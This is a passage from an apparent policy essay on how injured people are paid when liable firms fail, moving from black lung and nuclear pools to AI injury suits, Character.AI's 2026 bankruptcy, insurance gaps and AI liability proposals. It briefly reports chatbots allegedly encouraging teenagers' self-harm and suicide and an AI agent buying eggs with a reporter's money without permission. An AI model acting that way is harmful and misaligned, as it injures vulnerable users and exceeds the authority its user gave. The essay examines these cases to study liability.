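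Eight coal companies went bankrupt between 2014 and 2016. According to the Appalachian Citizens' Law Center (2020), three of them, Alpha Natural Resources, James River Coal and Patriot Coal, passed $865 million of black lung liability to the federal Black Lung Disability Trust Fund. GAO (2020) found that Alpha owed $494 million to 1,839 people and had put up $12 million in collateral, or 2.4% of the debt.

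The Labor Department first estimated the total for the three companies at $313 million to $325 million, so even collateral that matched this estimate would have covered less than 40% of the eventual bill. The department later blamed the increase on more frequent awards, higher medical costs and an underestimate of Patriot's future claims. But officials had also been lax in reviewing collateral. GAO told Congress in 2019 that the department did not regularly check whether self-insured operators needed to put up more.

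The miners kept their benefits, a much better result than asbestos victims got, but other people paid for those benefits. The fund's income comes from a per-ton coal tax that Congress created to make the industry pay instead of taxpayers. The Congressional Research Service (2019) reported that the fund was already borrowing from the Treasury. Coal production was falling, more miners were becoming ill, and the tax had just dropped to 50 cents a ton for underground coal and 25 cents for surface coal. A tax on an industry's output raises less money as the industry shrinks, which is also when more of its companies fail.

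The arrangement also gives operators little incentive to take care. An operator that puts up 2.4% of what it owes and then goes bankrupt leaves nearly all the cost of its dusty mines to other people.

### Pooling the risk across an industry

In the nuclear industry, the Price-Anderson Act addresses the problem in Shavell's example, where one utility could cause far more harm than it could pay for. Under the Act, which Congress passed in 1957 and later amended, the operator of a large reactor has to buy a set amount of private insurance. If an accident costs more than this, every operator in the country has to contribute, up to a maximum for each reactor. If the maximum were $150 million for each of 90 reactors, for example, the operators would contribute up to $13.5 billion in total.

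The operators pay these contributions only after an accident, and can spread them over several years. This is cheaper than keeping billions of dollars in reserve, but it exposes victims to the risk that some of the other operators will fail too. An accident bad enough to need the pool might also lead governments to close other reactors, which would leave their owners with less money when their contributions were due.

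The act also limits the industry's total liability, and beyond that limit victims would depend on Congress for more. An operator that causes a catastrophe pays the same maximum contribution as every other operator, although it also loses its reactor. The pool gives operators a reason to watch one another, since each would have to pay for a competitor's accident.

### Who bears the shortfall

| Safeguard | When the money is collected | Who bears a shortfall |
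|---|---|---|
| Unsecured promise | As each payment falls due | Recipient |
| Washington's reserves | Premiums before the injury, reserve at the award | Other employers, through higher premiums |
| New Jersey's commutation after a sale | After the employer sells up | Recipient, if the proceeds are gone |
| Lindsay's guarantee fund | Mostly from penalties and forfeited payments | The fund, then probably recipients |
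| Annuity from a life insurer | At settlement | Guaranty associations up to their limits, then recipients with large annuities |
| Manville trust | At the end of the bankruptcy | Claimants, especially later ones |
| Black Lung fund | Some collateral in advance, then a yearly tax | Coal companies, then taxpayers |
| Price-Anderson pool | Insurance in advance, the rest after an accident | Other operators up to a limit, then victims unless Congress pays |

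Whether the money comes from a careless employer or from a taxpayer matters a great deal for preventing injuries, even if the recipient may not care. Washington's 1911 law did more than most of the later schemes to make careless employers pay. Besides charging more in dangerous trades, the state could raise an employer's premiums if poor management made its workplace unusually dangerous. If a worker was hurt because a legally required safety guard was missing, the employer usually had to pay the fund an extra 50% of the award's lump-sum value. The state could inspect for missing guards, so fitting them was the kind of care that the insurer Shavell describes can observe.

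The firm must fund a reserve or buy an annuity in full when the award is made. If it is short of money by then, the recipient depends on insurance the firm bought before the accident, or on money from other firms or the public.

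## AI injury claims and the firms that would have to pay

Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, after two years of lawsuits over harm to teenagers. The people it still owes for injuries must share the proceeds from its remaining assets. The largest AI developers have far more money, but they have not been able to buy as much liability insurance as they want.

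### The injury suits

Nobody seems to keep a reliable count of injury suits against AI firms. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) charts reported incidents of harm, which have increased each year. But many incidents never lead to a lawsuit, and some of the largest AI lawsuits are about copyright.

The best-known injury suits involve chatbots and cars. Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after repeatedly discussing his mental health with OpenAI's ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that it had designed ChatGPT to make users psychologically dependent. In November 2025, families and users filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California on a single day. Four were about suicides and three about psychological harm to people who had survived.

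The form of payment probably matters most to people who survive their injuries. Parents whose teenager has died usually have no lost income to replace, so a lump sum may suit them. But someone who survives a breakdown at 25 may need treatment and be unable to work for decades.

In 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot driving software and awarded the victims more than $240 million. About $200 million of this was punitive damages, which are taxable, so only the remaining $43 million or so could have gone into tax-free annuities.

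### What the settlements pay

In January 2026, Character.AI settled several suits that accused it of pushing teenagers to self-harm and suicide (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). Google, which had hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology in 2024, was also a defendant and joined the settlement. The terms are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether any family will receive payments over time.

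Suppose one of these settlements promised a 15-year-old $20,000 a year for ten years, starting at 18. If the defendants bought an annuity through a qualified assignment in the spring, a life insurer owes the money and Character's bankruptcy does not affect the payments. If Character only promised to pay from its own funds, the teenager is now one of its creditors. A bankrupt company can also sometimes take back payments it made on old debts in the 90 days before it filed, a period that began in mid-July for Character.

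The biggest AI settlement does pay over time. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement agreement divides the money into four installments:

- $300 million just after the court's preliminary approval, which came in September 2025;
- $300 million just after final approval;
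- $450 million plus interest within a year of preliminary approval;
- $450 million plus interest within two years of preliminary approval.

This schedule probably suits Anthropic more than the authors. The settlement pays about $3,000 per book before legal fees, and nobody needs that sum to last until old age. The loss is in the past, so it can't grow. The authors bear the risk that Anthropic fails before September 2027, but someone paralyzed at 25 would bear a similar risk for fifty years. The settlement is therefore poor evidence that an AI firm would agree to pay for a person's lifelong care.

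### How Character ran out of money

Investors valued Character at $1 billion in 2023. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) cites figures that the news site 404 Media reported from a court declaration by Character's chief executive, Colin Adams. Character spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its total revenue peaked at $5.3 million a month. By August 2026 it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

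Adams blamed Character.ai's bankruptcy on "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", CBS News reported in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. But the company also acknowledged that its business would have been unsustainable even without the legal costs, according to Koebler (2026) in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*. The firm that would have to pay an injured person can therefore fail because computing is expensive, even if few other people have sued it.

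The lawsuits made Character harder to rescue. A bank it hired in August 2025 approached about 28 potential buyers and investors. Many liked the product but thought "the litigation and regulatory overhang" was too great. Only one made a proposal, and Character could not use it. This account comes from a declaration by the banker Character hired later, which Rijo (2026) describes in *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers*. The banker was trying to persuade the court to approve a quick auction, so he had a reason to stress how thoroughly Character had already looked for buyers.

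### What there was to sell

Disney offered $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive license to some of Character's technology, and paid $7.5 million of it before the bankruptcy. It had also gained the right to hire Character's employees. According to Rijo's *32 states say Character.ai sale rules block bids that would beat Disney* (2026), 66 of the 86 staff left for Disney before the sale, and Disney had budgeted $180 million for the staff and $20 million for the company.

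Creditors have no claim to most of that $200 million, because a company does not own its employees' future work. The lien on an employer's property that Wisconsin considered in 1910 might have worked against a sawmill, whose machines kept some value after the workers left. It would be much less effective against an AI firm whose most valuable engineers can take jobs elsewhere.

Thirty-one states and the District of Columbia objected to the auction rules, which required a rival to bid at least $21.7 million. They pointed out that Character would keep $5.5 million of Disney's advance even if a rival won. A rival bid of $15.2 million would therefore leave Character with $20 million after paying Disney a $700,000 fee for losing, the same amount as Disney's offer. The states also objected that approving the sale could confirm releases Character had given to its former chief executive and to Disney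 before the bankruptcy. If those releases are valid, Character has given up claims that might have raised money for its creditors.

The judge said he would overrule the objections to the auction rules (Rijo, *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules*, 2026). Character.ai did, however, drop a paragraph that would have treated a creditor's silence as consent to the sale.

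The auction for the app itself went better than Character's earlier search for a buyer. A company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, backed by the New York investment firm Octave Advisors, opened with $10 million and won with a bid of over $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) gives the cash portion. Here are the main sums:

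| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Character's debts at filing | More than $50 million |
| Disney's license | $20 million, including $7.5 million paid in advance |
| Winning bid for the app | Over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash |
| Character's losses in August 2026 | $8 million to $9 million a month |

The debt figure comes from Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The court still has to approve both sales. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the hearing is on December 7 and 8, and the company expects to complete the sales around December 31. Forty-two attorneys general moved to block the sale in November, mainly over the privacy of children's chats.

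### Where injured people rank

The bankruptcy automatically stopped lawsuits against Character. An injured person can still file a claim, but usually as an unsecured creditor, alongside suppliers with unpaid bills. Lenders with a lien are paid first, followed by the costs of the bankruptcy and some debts that Congress has given priority, such as recent wages and many taxes. Congress also gave priority to people injured by drunk drivers, but not to people injured by chatbots or driverless cars.

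The two sales would bring in about $37 million in new cash. If Character kept losing money at August's rate until December 31, it would use up more than $20 million of that. Its costs have probably fallen since most of the staff left, although it now has to pay bankruptcy lawyers and bankers.

Suppose $15 million is left for unsecured creditors. If they are owed $50 million, each gets 30 cents on the dollar. If injured people and state governments prove another $100 million in claims, each gets 10 cents. Someone who needs $50,000 of care a year for 30 years, worth about $980,000 today, would then receive $98,000, which covers less than two years.

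A promise from Character to pay this person yearly would not help much. A bankruptcy court values debts as of the day the company filed, so the 30 promised payments would become a single claim, and the person would receive a fraction of it.

The buyers would not have to make up the difference. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), Character asks to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", as far as bankruptcy law allows. In 2003, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware let a buyer take an airline's assets free of employees' discrimination claims, so injury claims may well be treated the same way. The new owner could then keep the app running, and perhaps make it profitable, without owing anything to the teenagers the app had already harmed. But if buyers did inherit the claims, they would offer less or stay away, as they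 did before the bankruptcy, and there would be less money to share.

Injured people may be able to collect from other defendants. A bankruptcy does not usually stop a suit against a solvent co-defendant, and Google could pay any of these claims in full. Google was a defendant in the cases that families settled in January. Injured users of a small chatbot company with no such partner could collect only from the company and its insurance.

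### People who do not know they are hurt

Character.ai has had about 163 million users. The company argued in a filing that they were not creditors entitled to notice, and that even emailing them all would cost too much (Rijo, *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors*, 2026). It planned to tell them through its blog and app.

That is reasonable for most users, whom the app never harmed. But suppose a 13-year-old began to self-harm after using the app in 2025, and the parents never made the connection. In *In re Grossman's* (2010), the federal appeals court that covers Delaware held that a person's claim can arise when a product exposes them to harm, even if the injury appears after the bankruptcy. The woman in that case had bought building products in 1977 and learned almost thirty years later that she had mesothelioma. By the same reasoning, the 13-year-old might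 already have a claim against Character.

Having a claim so early can be a disadvantage. Creditors normally have to file by a deadline, and the child could miss it without knowing they had a claim. A court might later decide that a blog post had not been adequate notice. In 2016 another federal appeals court let some owners of General Motors cars sue the company that had bought GM's business out of bankruptcy, because the old company had not told them about a defect in their ignition switches. But GM should have known about the defect from its records, while Character may have no way of knowing which of its 163 million users it has harmed.

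If the child wins that argument in 2032, the old company will probably have no money left. The sale terms that Character has announced include no fund for people who discover their injuries later, whereas the asbestos trusts set aside money for them. The size of such a fund would be even harder to estimate than it was for asbestos, because doctors can usually link mesothelioma to asbestos, but a teenager's depression could have many causes.

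The evidence might also be lost, because Smirks and Pangs will not receive the accounts of users under 18 or their associated data, and Character did not say in its announcement whether anyone will keep a copy. The states estimate that 2.1 million American accounts belong to minors. Withholding their chats from the buyer protects children's privacy, but those chats could be the best evidence of what the app told them. One child, called A.D. in the court papers, has already appeared in the case through a guardian, so at least some families are watching the sale.

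### Developers with billions in revenue

Anthropic's finances are very different from Character's. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune described in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The most severe paralysis costs about $6.1 million over a lifetime for someone injured at 25, and at that rate Anthropic takes in as much every 48 minutes. It could easily buy annuities for a hundred badly injured people.

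It is less clear that anyone should rely on Anthropic for a payment due in 2060. The company had an operating loss of $567 million for the quarter and a net loss of $23.3 billion, mostly from a non-cash accounting charge. The filing also lists about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is more than 13 years of revenue at the current rate.

If Anthropic ever failed, its commitments to suppliers could reduce what injured people received. Suppliers could claim damages for broken contracts, and those claims would generally rank equally with injury claims. Suppose the company had $20 billion left and owed $2 billion to injured people and $98 billion to suppliers. Everyone would get 20 cents on the dollar. Without the suppliers' claims, the injured people would be paid in full.

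Anthropic may keep growing, in which case none of this will happen. But a recipient gains nothing from taking that risk, because even if Anthropic does well, they receive the same $50,000 a year that a life insurer would pay.

### Small firms and open-weight models

Many companies whose AI could injure someone are much smaller than Character. Suppose three people start a company that sells a tutoring chatbot built on a model they rent from a large developer. They have $50,000 in the bank and no valuable equipment. If the chatbot encouraged a pupil to self-harm, the company could not pay for even a few years of treatment. The pupil could try suing the developer, which might answer that the tutoring company wrote the chatbot's instructions and chose to sell the product to children.

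Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make injury claims harder. The maker may earn nothing from a particular user and never see the conversation, and it cannot withdraw copies already downloaded. Some makers are rich companies that could pay a large judgment, but others are academic groups or volunteers.

To save money, Character itself had switched from developing its own models to adapting open-weight ones, as Adams explained in the declaration. A teenager harmed after the switch might therefore be able to sue Character or the model's original maker. Character adapted the model and ran the app, but it is bankrupt. The original maker may still have money, but the teenager would have to show that the original model caused the harm, not Character's changes.

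### What insurers will cover

Many businesses already have some insurance against harm from AI without having asked for it. Commercial general liability policies cover injuries to customers and other outsiders, and may apply whether a person or a computer made the mistake. Cyber policies can cover a leak of personal records.

Insurers are narrowing this cover. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude bodily injury caused by generative AI. EconoFact points out that exclusions are hard to apply when nobody can prove that AI was involved, for example in writing malware. But a family suing over a chatbot's messages has to prove that AI was involved, which makes the exclusion easier to apply.

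Other insurers see an opportunity. Several start-ups, including Armilla AI and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, help price AI risks or offer policies for them. Most of the new policies are narrow, and some cover risks that ordinary policies already covered.

The largest AI developers want more insurance than insurers will sell them. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million in insurance for new AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million would cover only a small part of a lawsuit for several billion. OpenAI and Anthropic have considered using investors' money to pay claims, which would protect injured people only while the money lasted.

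A rich company can also set up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. Google and Microsoft already have captives, according to *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026). A captive may hold money specifically for claims, which is better than an unsecured promise. But Trout doubts that a captive is independent enough to make its parent more careful.

Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, is more hopeful about outside insurers. In the 1970s, insurers had very little data on nuclear accidents, but their estimate of one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation turned out to be roughly right. A government report had estimated one in 20,000. Trout also credits insurers' inspectors with helping to halve workplace injury rates between 1926 and 1945, after workers' compensation had made employers clearly liable.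 Machines and working practices improved over the same period, so it is hard to say how much insurers contributed.

Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor, and Josephine Wolff, a professor of cybersecurity policy, doubt that liability insurers will price AI cover in ways that make firms safer. Trout concedes that insurers sometimes find it cheaper to hire lawyers than to reduce harm. After some cyberattacks, lawyers supplied by insurers stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. If an AI assistant leaked a patient's records, the same practice could make it much harder for the patient to prove, six years later, that a fraud had started with the leak.

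### Claims that arrive after the policy ends

An injured person also needs the policy to cover their claim when they make it. An occurrence policy covers injuries that happen during the policy year, even if the claim comes decades later. A claims-made policy covers only claims made during the policy year, usually for events after a set date. Most general liability policies are occurrence policies, while most cyber and professional policies are claims-made.

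Suppose a chatbot harms a 13-year-old in 2026, and the child sues at 19, in 2032. Many states allow this because they pause the time limit for suing until a child turns 18. An occurrence policy from 2026 could still pay, even if the developer had closed, as long as earlier claims had not used up its coverage limit. A claims-made policy from 2026 would pay nothing. The developer would need a policy in 2032 that covered harm from 2026, and a developer that went bankrupt in 2028 would not have one.

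A company that is closing can often pay for an extended reporting period, which gives people more time to make claims under its last policy. But it has to pay when it has the least money to spare, and the extra time may be too short. If the developer closed in 2028 and bought three more years, the cover would end in 2031, a year before the child sued.

Some injured children could have no insurance to claim on, because the developer's general liability policy may exclude generative AI and its technology policy may exclude bodily injury, as many technology policies do. Each exclusion would make sense if the other policy covered the harm.

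Claims-made cover can also disappear while the developer is still in business. Trout notes that insurers quickly limited terrorism cover or stopped selling it after the September 11 attacks cost them $32.5 billion. If a large AI disaster had the same effect in 2029, developers might be able to renew their claims-made policies only with an AI exclusion. The exclusion would apply to every claim made from then on, including claims from people a chatbot harmed in 2026, when the developer was fully insured.

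## How AI liability proposals would pay victims

By the time a child harmed by a chatbot in 2026 grows up, the developer may be bankrupt and its insurance may have lapsed. Scholars and policy groups have proposed other sources of money, including industry funds, taxpayers, rival developers and bond investors. Most of these proposals specify who should pay and when, but not whether the injured person would receive a lump sum or periodic payments.

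### Paying without proof of fault

Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, proposes a scheme much like those of 1911. Under a federal statute, the companies that make and deploy AI systems would pay for all physical injuries arising from their use, even if nobody had been careless. An agency would decide claims and award benefits from a schedule, covering both financial losses and others such as pain. In exchange, injured people could no longer sue under state law for injuries the statute covered.

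Logue's argument depends on who can reduce the risk and who can insure it. Companies can make driverless cars safer, but passengers have little reason to choose the safer ones, because their health and disability insurers charge the same premium either way. The remaining injuries are mostly unrelated to one another, so insurers can spread the cost. Bad financial advice is different because a market crash hurts every client at once. Logue would leave those claims to the ordinary courts.

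A benefit schedule sets the amount paid for each injury, but someone still has to decide when to pay it. Even if the statute provided periodic benefits, most serious claims might settle for a lump sum, as they do in workers' compensation, unless Congress restricted settlements.

*Who Foots the Bill?* (Tran 2025) proposes that the government pay for a narrower group of injuries, those caused by tests in regulatory sandboxes. In these programs, firms test new products under supervision while the regulator relaxes some of the rules. Tran argues that a government that sets up such tests helps create the risk and should share the cost. Someone harmed by a test would have to show that the AI system caused the harm, but not that anyone was at fault. At present, the firms usually bear all the liability, and Utah's program expressly rules out payment by the state.

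Tran leaves the details to each country and does not discuss the form of payment. The proposal is modeled on vaccine injury programs, which pay victims in quite different ways. Britain's pays a lump sum, set at £120,000 in 2007, to people who are at least 60% disabled. The American program can pay for a lifetime of care. It is funded by a tax on each dose of 75 cents for every disease the vaccine prevents, so the people and insurers who buy vaccines pay for it, rather than taxpayers in general.

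By law, the American program pays an award's present value as a lump sum, but the official who decides the case can order that some of the money be spent on an annuity. A badly injured child typically gets cash for lost earnings, pain and the first year of care, and an annuity that pays for later care until the child dies. This closely resembles a structured settlement and has the same weakness, because the annuity follows a care plan written at the time of the award.

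The vaccine program also relies on a government table of the injuries each vaccine can cause and how soon they appear. If a child's injury matches the table, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it. Nobody could yet write such a table for chatbots, so a depressed teenager would still have to prove that the chatbot caused the harm, which is the hardest part of the case.

### A fund for mistakes by AI agents

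*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) considers AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. One agent, OpenAI's Operator, spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission. The paper compares lawsuits (the stick), immunity from lawsuits in exchange for safety measures (the carrot) and a no-fault fund (the net).

A fund would spare users from disputes over whether they were partly at fault. In Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia, a claimant who was even 1% at fault generally cannot recover damages for negligence. The reporter had logged Operator into his grocery account, so a developer could argue that he was partly to blame.

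Haykel would start with a small pilot fund, for example one covering unauthorized transactions above a minimum amount. Haykel does not discuss the form of payment, but a lump sum suits these losses because they are in the past and easy to measure. Nobody has enough data to set the right contributions for a larger fund. If joining it were voluntary, the safest developers might stay out to avoid paying for riskier ones. Developers might also take less care if the fund paid for their mistakes.

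Haykel suggests two ways to combine a fund with lawsuits. The first follows no-fault car insurance, which pays people with minor injuries quickly and lets those with severe injuries sue. That would send the people who most need a lifetime income to court, where they would usually get a lump sum. The second follows the US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which pays if the company responsible cannot or will not, and then tries to recover the money from the company. This would be better for people who need long-term care, since the payments could continue during the dispute. Lindsay's guarantee fund of 1913 would have worked in much the same way.

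Immunity can also change who pays. Under a 2025 Senate bill called the RISE Act, developers that published enough information about their AI systems would be immune from suits over errors the systems made while licensed professionals were using them. If an AI system gave a doctor bad advice, the patient would have to seek compensation from the doctor, whose malpractice insurer would probably pay. That insurer may well outlast a young AI company, but the policy might be too small to cover a lifetime of care.

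### Paying for a catastrophe

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, borrows from the rules for nuclear power. After an AI catastrophe, or an event that could easily have become one, only the model's developer would be liable, without proof of fault and up to a limit. Developers would have to buy insurance, and the limit would be well above what they could pay by themselves. Trout thinks that raising the limit far beyond, say, $200 billion would not make developers more careful.

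Insurance also adds an outside estimate of the danger, which matters because the developers that move fastest may be the ones that most underestimate it. An insurer that judged the danger to be greater would charge them a high premium. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that no-fault liability generally helps insurers make companies safer. But *Acting with AI* (2026) warns that insurance alone can make developers less careful, unless their liability depends on factors such as whether they checked that a system stayed within its limits.

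*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that the limit on nuclear liability helps victims get paid quickly but does nothing to reduce the damage. If an AI catastrophe caused $500 billion in losses and liability were limited to $200 billion, victims would receive 40 cents on the dollar.

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that rival developers cover whatever damages the responsible firm cannot pay. Each would contribute according to its riskiness, estimated from figures such as its computing power and AI revenue. If a firm caused $50 billion in damage and could pay only $20 billion, four rivals with risk shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% would cover the remaining $30 billion by paying $12 billion, $9 billion, $6 billion and $3 billion. Friedman expects this to make developers watch one another and share safety tools.

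Under the simplest rule, rivals would pay only once the responsible firm had run out of money. This gives the firm the most reason to be careful, but victims might have to wait while a bankruptcy court worked out what was left. Friedman also considers having rivals pay earlier and letting the responsible firm repay them over time. Victims could then receive a lump sum even though the firm paid in installments. The rule would also need to define which firms count as rivals. If an illness appeared 15 years after an accident, some firms that were developing AI at the time of the accident might have closed, and some current developers might not have existed then.

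Investors could provide the money instead, through catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) describes how such bonds would work for AI. Investors would put money into a separate company, which would hold it in safe assets, and the developer would pay them a yearly return. If a catastrophe happened, some or all of the money would go toward compensation. Otherwise the investors would get it back.

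The investors would want a high return because nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is. The proposal assumes 10% to 14% a year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they could support a bond of about $350 million to $500 million. At 10%, their payments to investors would take ten years to add up to $500 million, but the full $500 million would be available to victims from the first day.

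The bond's terms also have to define a catastrophe. If the bond pays only after a court awards damages, the money will probably go to the right people, but slowly. If it pays as soon as an AI system does something measurable, such as gaining access to a certain amount of resources, the money arrives quickly, but the event may have hurt nobody. AI Frontiers suggests setting the money aside after the measurable event and releasing it once a court confirms liability.

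Catastrophe bonds are a poor source of money for long-tail harm because they usually last only a few years, after which the investors take their money back. The contract would also have to direct the money to victims, because a payment to a bankrupt developer could end up with its other creditors.

| Proposal | Who pays | What triggers payment | Where the money comes from | Form of payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
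| Logue | Makers and deployers | Physical injury from an AI system | Insurance, through higher product prices | Scheduled benefits |
| Tran | Government | Harm from a supervised test | Public funds | Not specified |
| Haykel's no-fault fund | AI companies | Harm in a covered category | Contributions to a common fund | Not specified |
| Trout | Developer, up to a limit | Catastrophe or near miss | Compulsory insurance | Not specified |
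| Friedman | Rival developers | Damages the responsible firm cannot pay, or another set threshold | Contributions after the event | Not specified |
| AI Frontiers | Bond investors | Court award, measurable event or industry-wide losses | Money held in advance | Not specified |

### Europe's new rules on defective products

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive came into force in December 2024 and applies to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. The EU withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in February 2025.

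That date is also the deadline for member states to put the directive into national law. A directive binds governments, so an injured person generally cannot use it directly against a private company. If a country misses the deadline, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but the person may lose some of the new protections.

The directive treats software as a product, including AI systems used online. It exempts free and open-source software developed and supplied outside a business. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can presume the defect or the causal link if it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

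Compensation covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use for work. A teenager with diagnosed depression could therefore have a claim, but a patient whose records leaked probably could not claim for the leak alone, because the records are still intact.

People normally have three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. They must also sue within ten years of the product going on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification to the product starts a new ten-year period, which could matter for chatbots that developers update every few months.

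Suppose a chatbot goes on sale in January 2027 and harms a 13-year-old that year. Unless the developer substantially modifies it, the right to sue ends in January 2037, when the child is about 23. The 25-year limit would extend this to 2052 only if the injury itself took years to appear. Someone whose depression was obvious at 14 but who learned of the chatbot's role at 25 would probably be too late to sue.

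The directive leaves the form of payment to national law. Under Germany's 1989 product liability act, claimants receive periodic payments for future lost earnings and extra needs, and can demand a lump sum only for a compelling reason. Irish courts still mostly award lump sums, so claimants in Germany and Ireland with the same injury from the same chatbot could be paid in different ways.

A 25-year limit is of little use to victims if the liable company closes after five years. The directive does not require manufacturers to carry insurance. It allows countries to set up compensation schemes, preferably not publicly funded, for people whose claims fail because the liable company is insolvent or has closed.

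### Arguments for narrower liability

Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that making companies pay for every injury could leave consumers worse off. Suppose a household robot causes an injury that costs $100,000 to treat, and the owner's health insurance already covers the treatment. If the manufacturer also has to insure against the injury, the robot becomes more expensive, and the owner pays twice for much the same protection. Consumers benefit only if the extra liability prevents enough injuries to make up for the added expense.

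Most consumers already have some insurance, but Logue and Geistfeld disagree about what that means for liability. Logue thinks this insurance makes people indifferent to risky products, so the manufacturer should pay. Geistfeld thinks it already provides part of the compensation victims need. Geistfeld's view may influence judges because Geistfeld leads a project on AI liability at the American Law Institute, and American courts often follow the institute's summaries of the law.

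The argument seems strongest for hospital bills and weakest for lifelong care. American health insurance pays for little long-term help with washing, dressing and eating, and a 13-year-old has no disability insurance to replace future wages. In the worst cases, long-term care and lost wages can make up most of the claim.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) prefers negligence for a different reason. AI models can greatly benefit people who never pay the developer, for example when a published model helps defenders find security flaws. A developer that had to pay for all the harm but collected only some of the benefit might hold back a useful model. Under a negligence rule, a court can take the benefits into account.

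Ramakrishnan also applies Shavell's point about negligence and judgment-proof firms to a developer that can release a model in two ways. Both have a 1% chance of causing a disaster, but the disaster would cost $1 trillion with the safer release and $5 trillion with the more profitable one. If the developer has $900 billion and is liable whatever it does, its expected loss is $9 billion either way, so it chooses the more profitable release. Under a negligence rule, choosing the safer release might eliminate that expected loss.

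That incentive leaves some victims without compensation, because a developer that took reasonable care owes them nothing. Ramakrishnan would make some cases easier to win. If a chatbot encouraged a user's suicide, for example, the jury could infer negligence from the encouragement alone. The family would still have to prove that the chatbot caused the death.

In a smaller change, California has barred companies since January 1, 2026 from defending themselves by arguing that the AI system, rather than the company, caused the harm, according to Baker Botts' *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense*. *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* (Lyons, 2025) opposes special liability rules for AI altogether, partly because large companies can cope with them more easily than start-ups and nonprofits.

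### Where the workplace comparison breaks down

Workers' compensation replaces part of a wage, but many people whom AI systems could injure don't earn one. A formula that pays two-thirds of lost wages would give nothing to a 13-year-old without a job. For injured children, the American vaccine program instead calculates lost earnings from age 18 using the average earnings of private-sector workers, minus taxes and the cost of health insurance, so nobody has to predict what career a child would have had. If the average were $1,200 a week, a child who could never work would have lost $62,400 a year before those deductions. If the child can do some work, someone still has to judge how much earning capacity is gone.

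Employers know who works for them. They can offer an injured worker a lighter job, and a state can check their payroll to set their premiums. An AI company may know a user only by an email address, and it has no relationship with a pedestrian hit by a car running its software. A fund could charge companies by revenue or usage, but this would not work for a developer who gives away an open-weight model and cannot count its users.

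The bargain behind workers' compensation is also harder to justify for that pedestrian, who did not choose the car, than for workers, who gave up lawsuits against an employer they had chosen. Haykel suggests that lawmakers could protect developers from claims by customers who chose a product while keeping developers liable to everyone else.

Under a no-fault scheme, victims don't have to prove that anyone was careless, but they still have to show what caused their injury. This is often harder with AI than in a factory. The cause is obvious when a machine cuts off a worker's hand, but rarely when a teenager becomes depressed. Workers' compensation has had similar trouble with diseases, such as lung cancer in a miner who smoked.

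*Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan 2026) considers AI systems that act as doctors. A patient may get worse because the system made a mistake, the patient skipped the medicine, or the disease progressed. If the records show which of these happened, a court can hold the developer liable only for its system's mistakes. If they do not, making the developer pay for every bad result also compensates patients for harm from skipping their medicine. Developers can design the records as well as the medical advice, so they may design the records with future lawsuits in mind.

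Doubt about what caused the harm can also favor a lump sum. If someone who needs $50,000 of care a year settles for 30% of the claim because of that doubt, yearly payments of $15,000 will never buy enough care. British claimants who are partly to blame for an accident face the same problem.

One AI fault can injure many people at once. Most factory accidents in 1910 were unrelated, despite occasional disasters such as the one at the Cherry mine. An insurer with 10,000 customers, each with a 0.1% yearly chance of a $1 million injury, would expect to pay $10 million a year. If the injuries were independent, it would get more than 20 claims in a year only about once every 600 years. If one faulty software update could injure all 10,000 people, the average would still be $10 million a year, but the insurer would pay nothing in most years and $10 billion in the year of the update.

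An AI catastrophe could also reduce the value of the assets meant to pay for it. According to AI Frontiers, such an event would probably push down the share prices of AI companies. A developer that planned to pay victims by selling shares would then raise much less than it expected.

### Matching the payment to the harm

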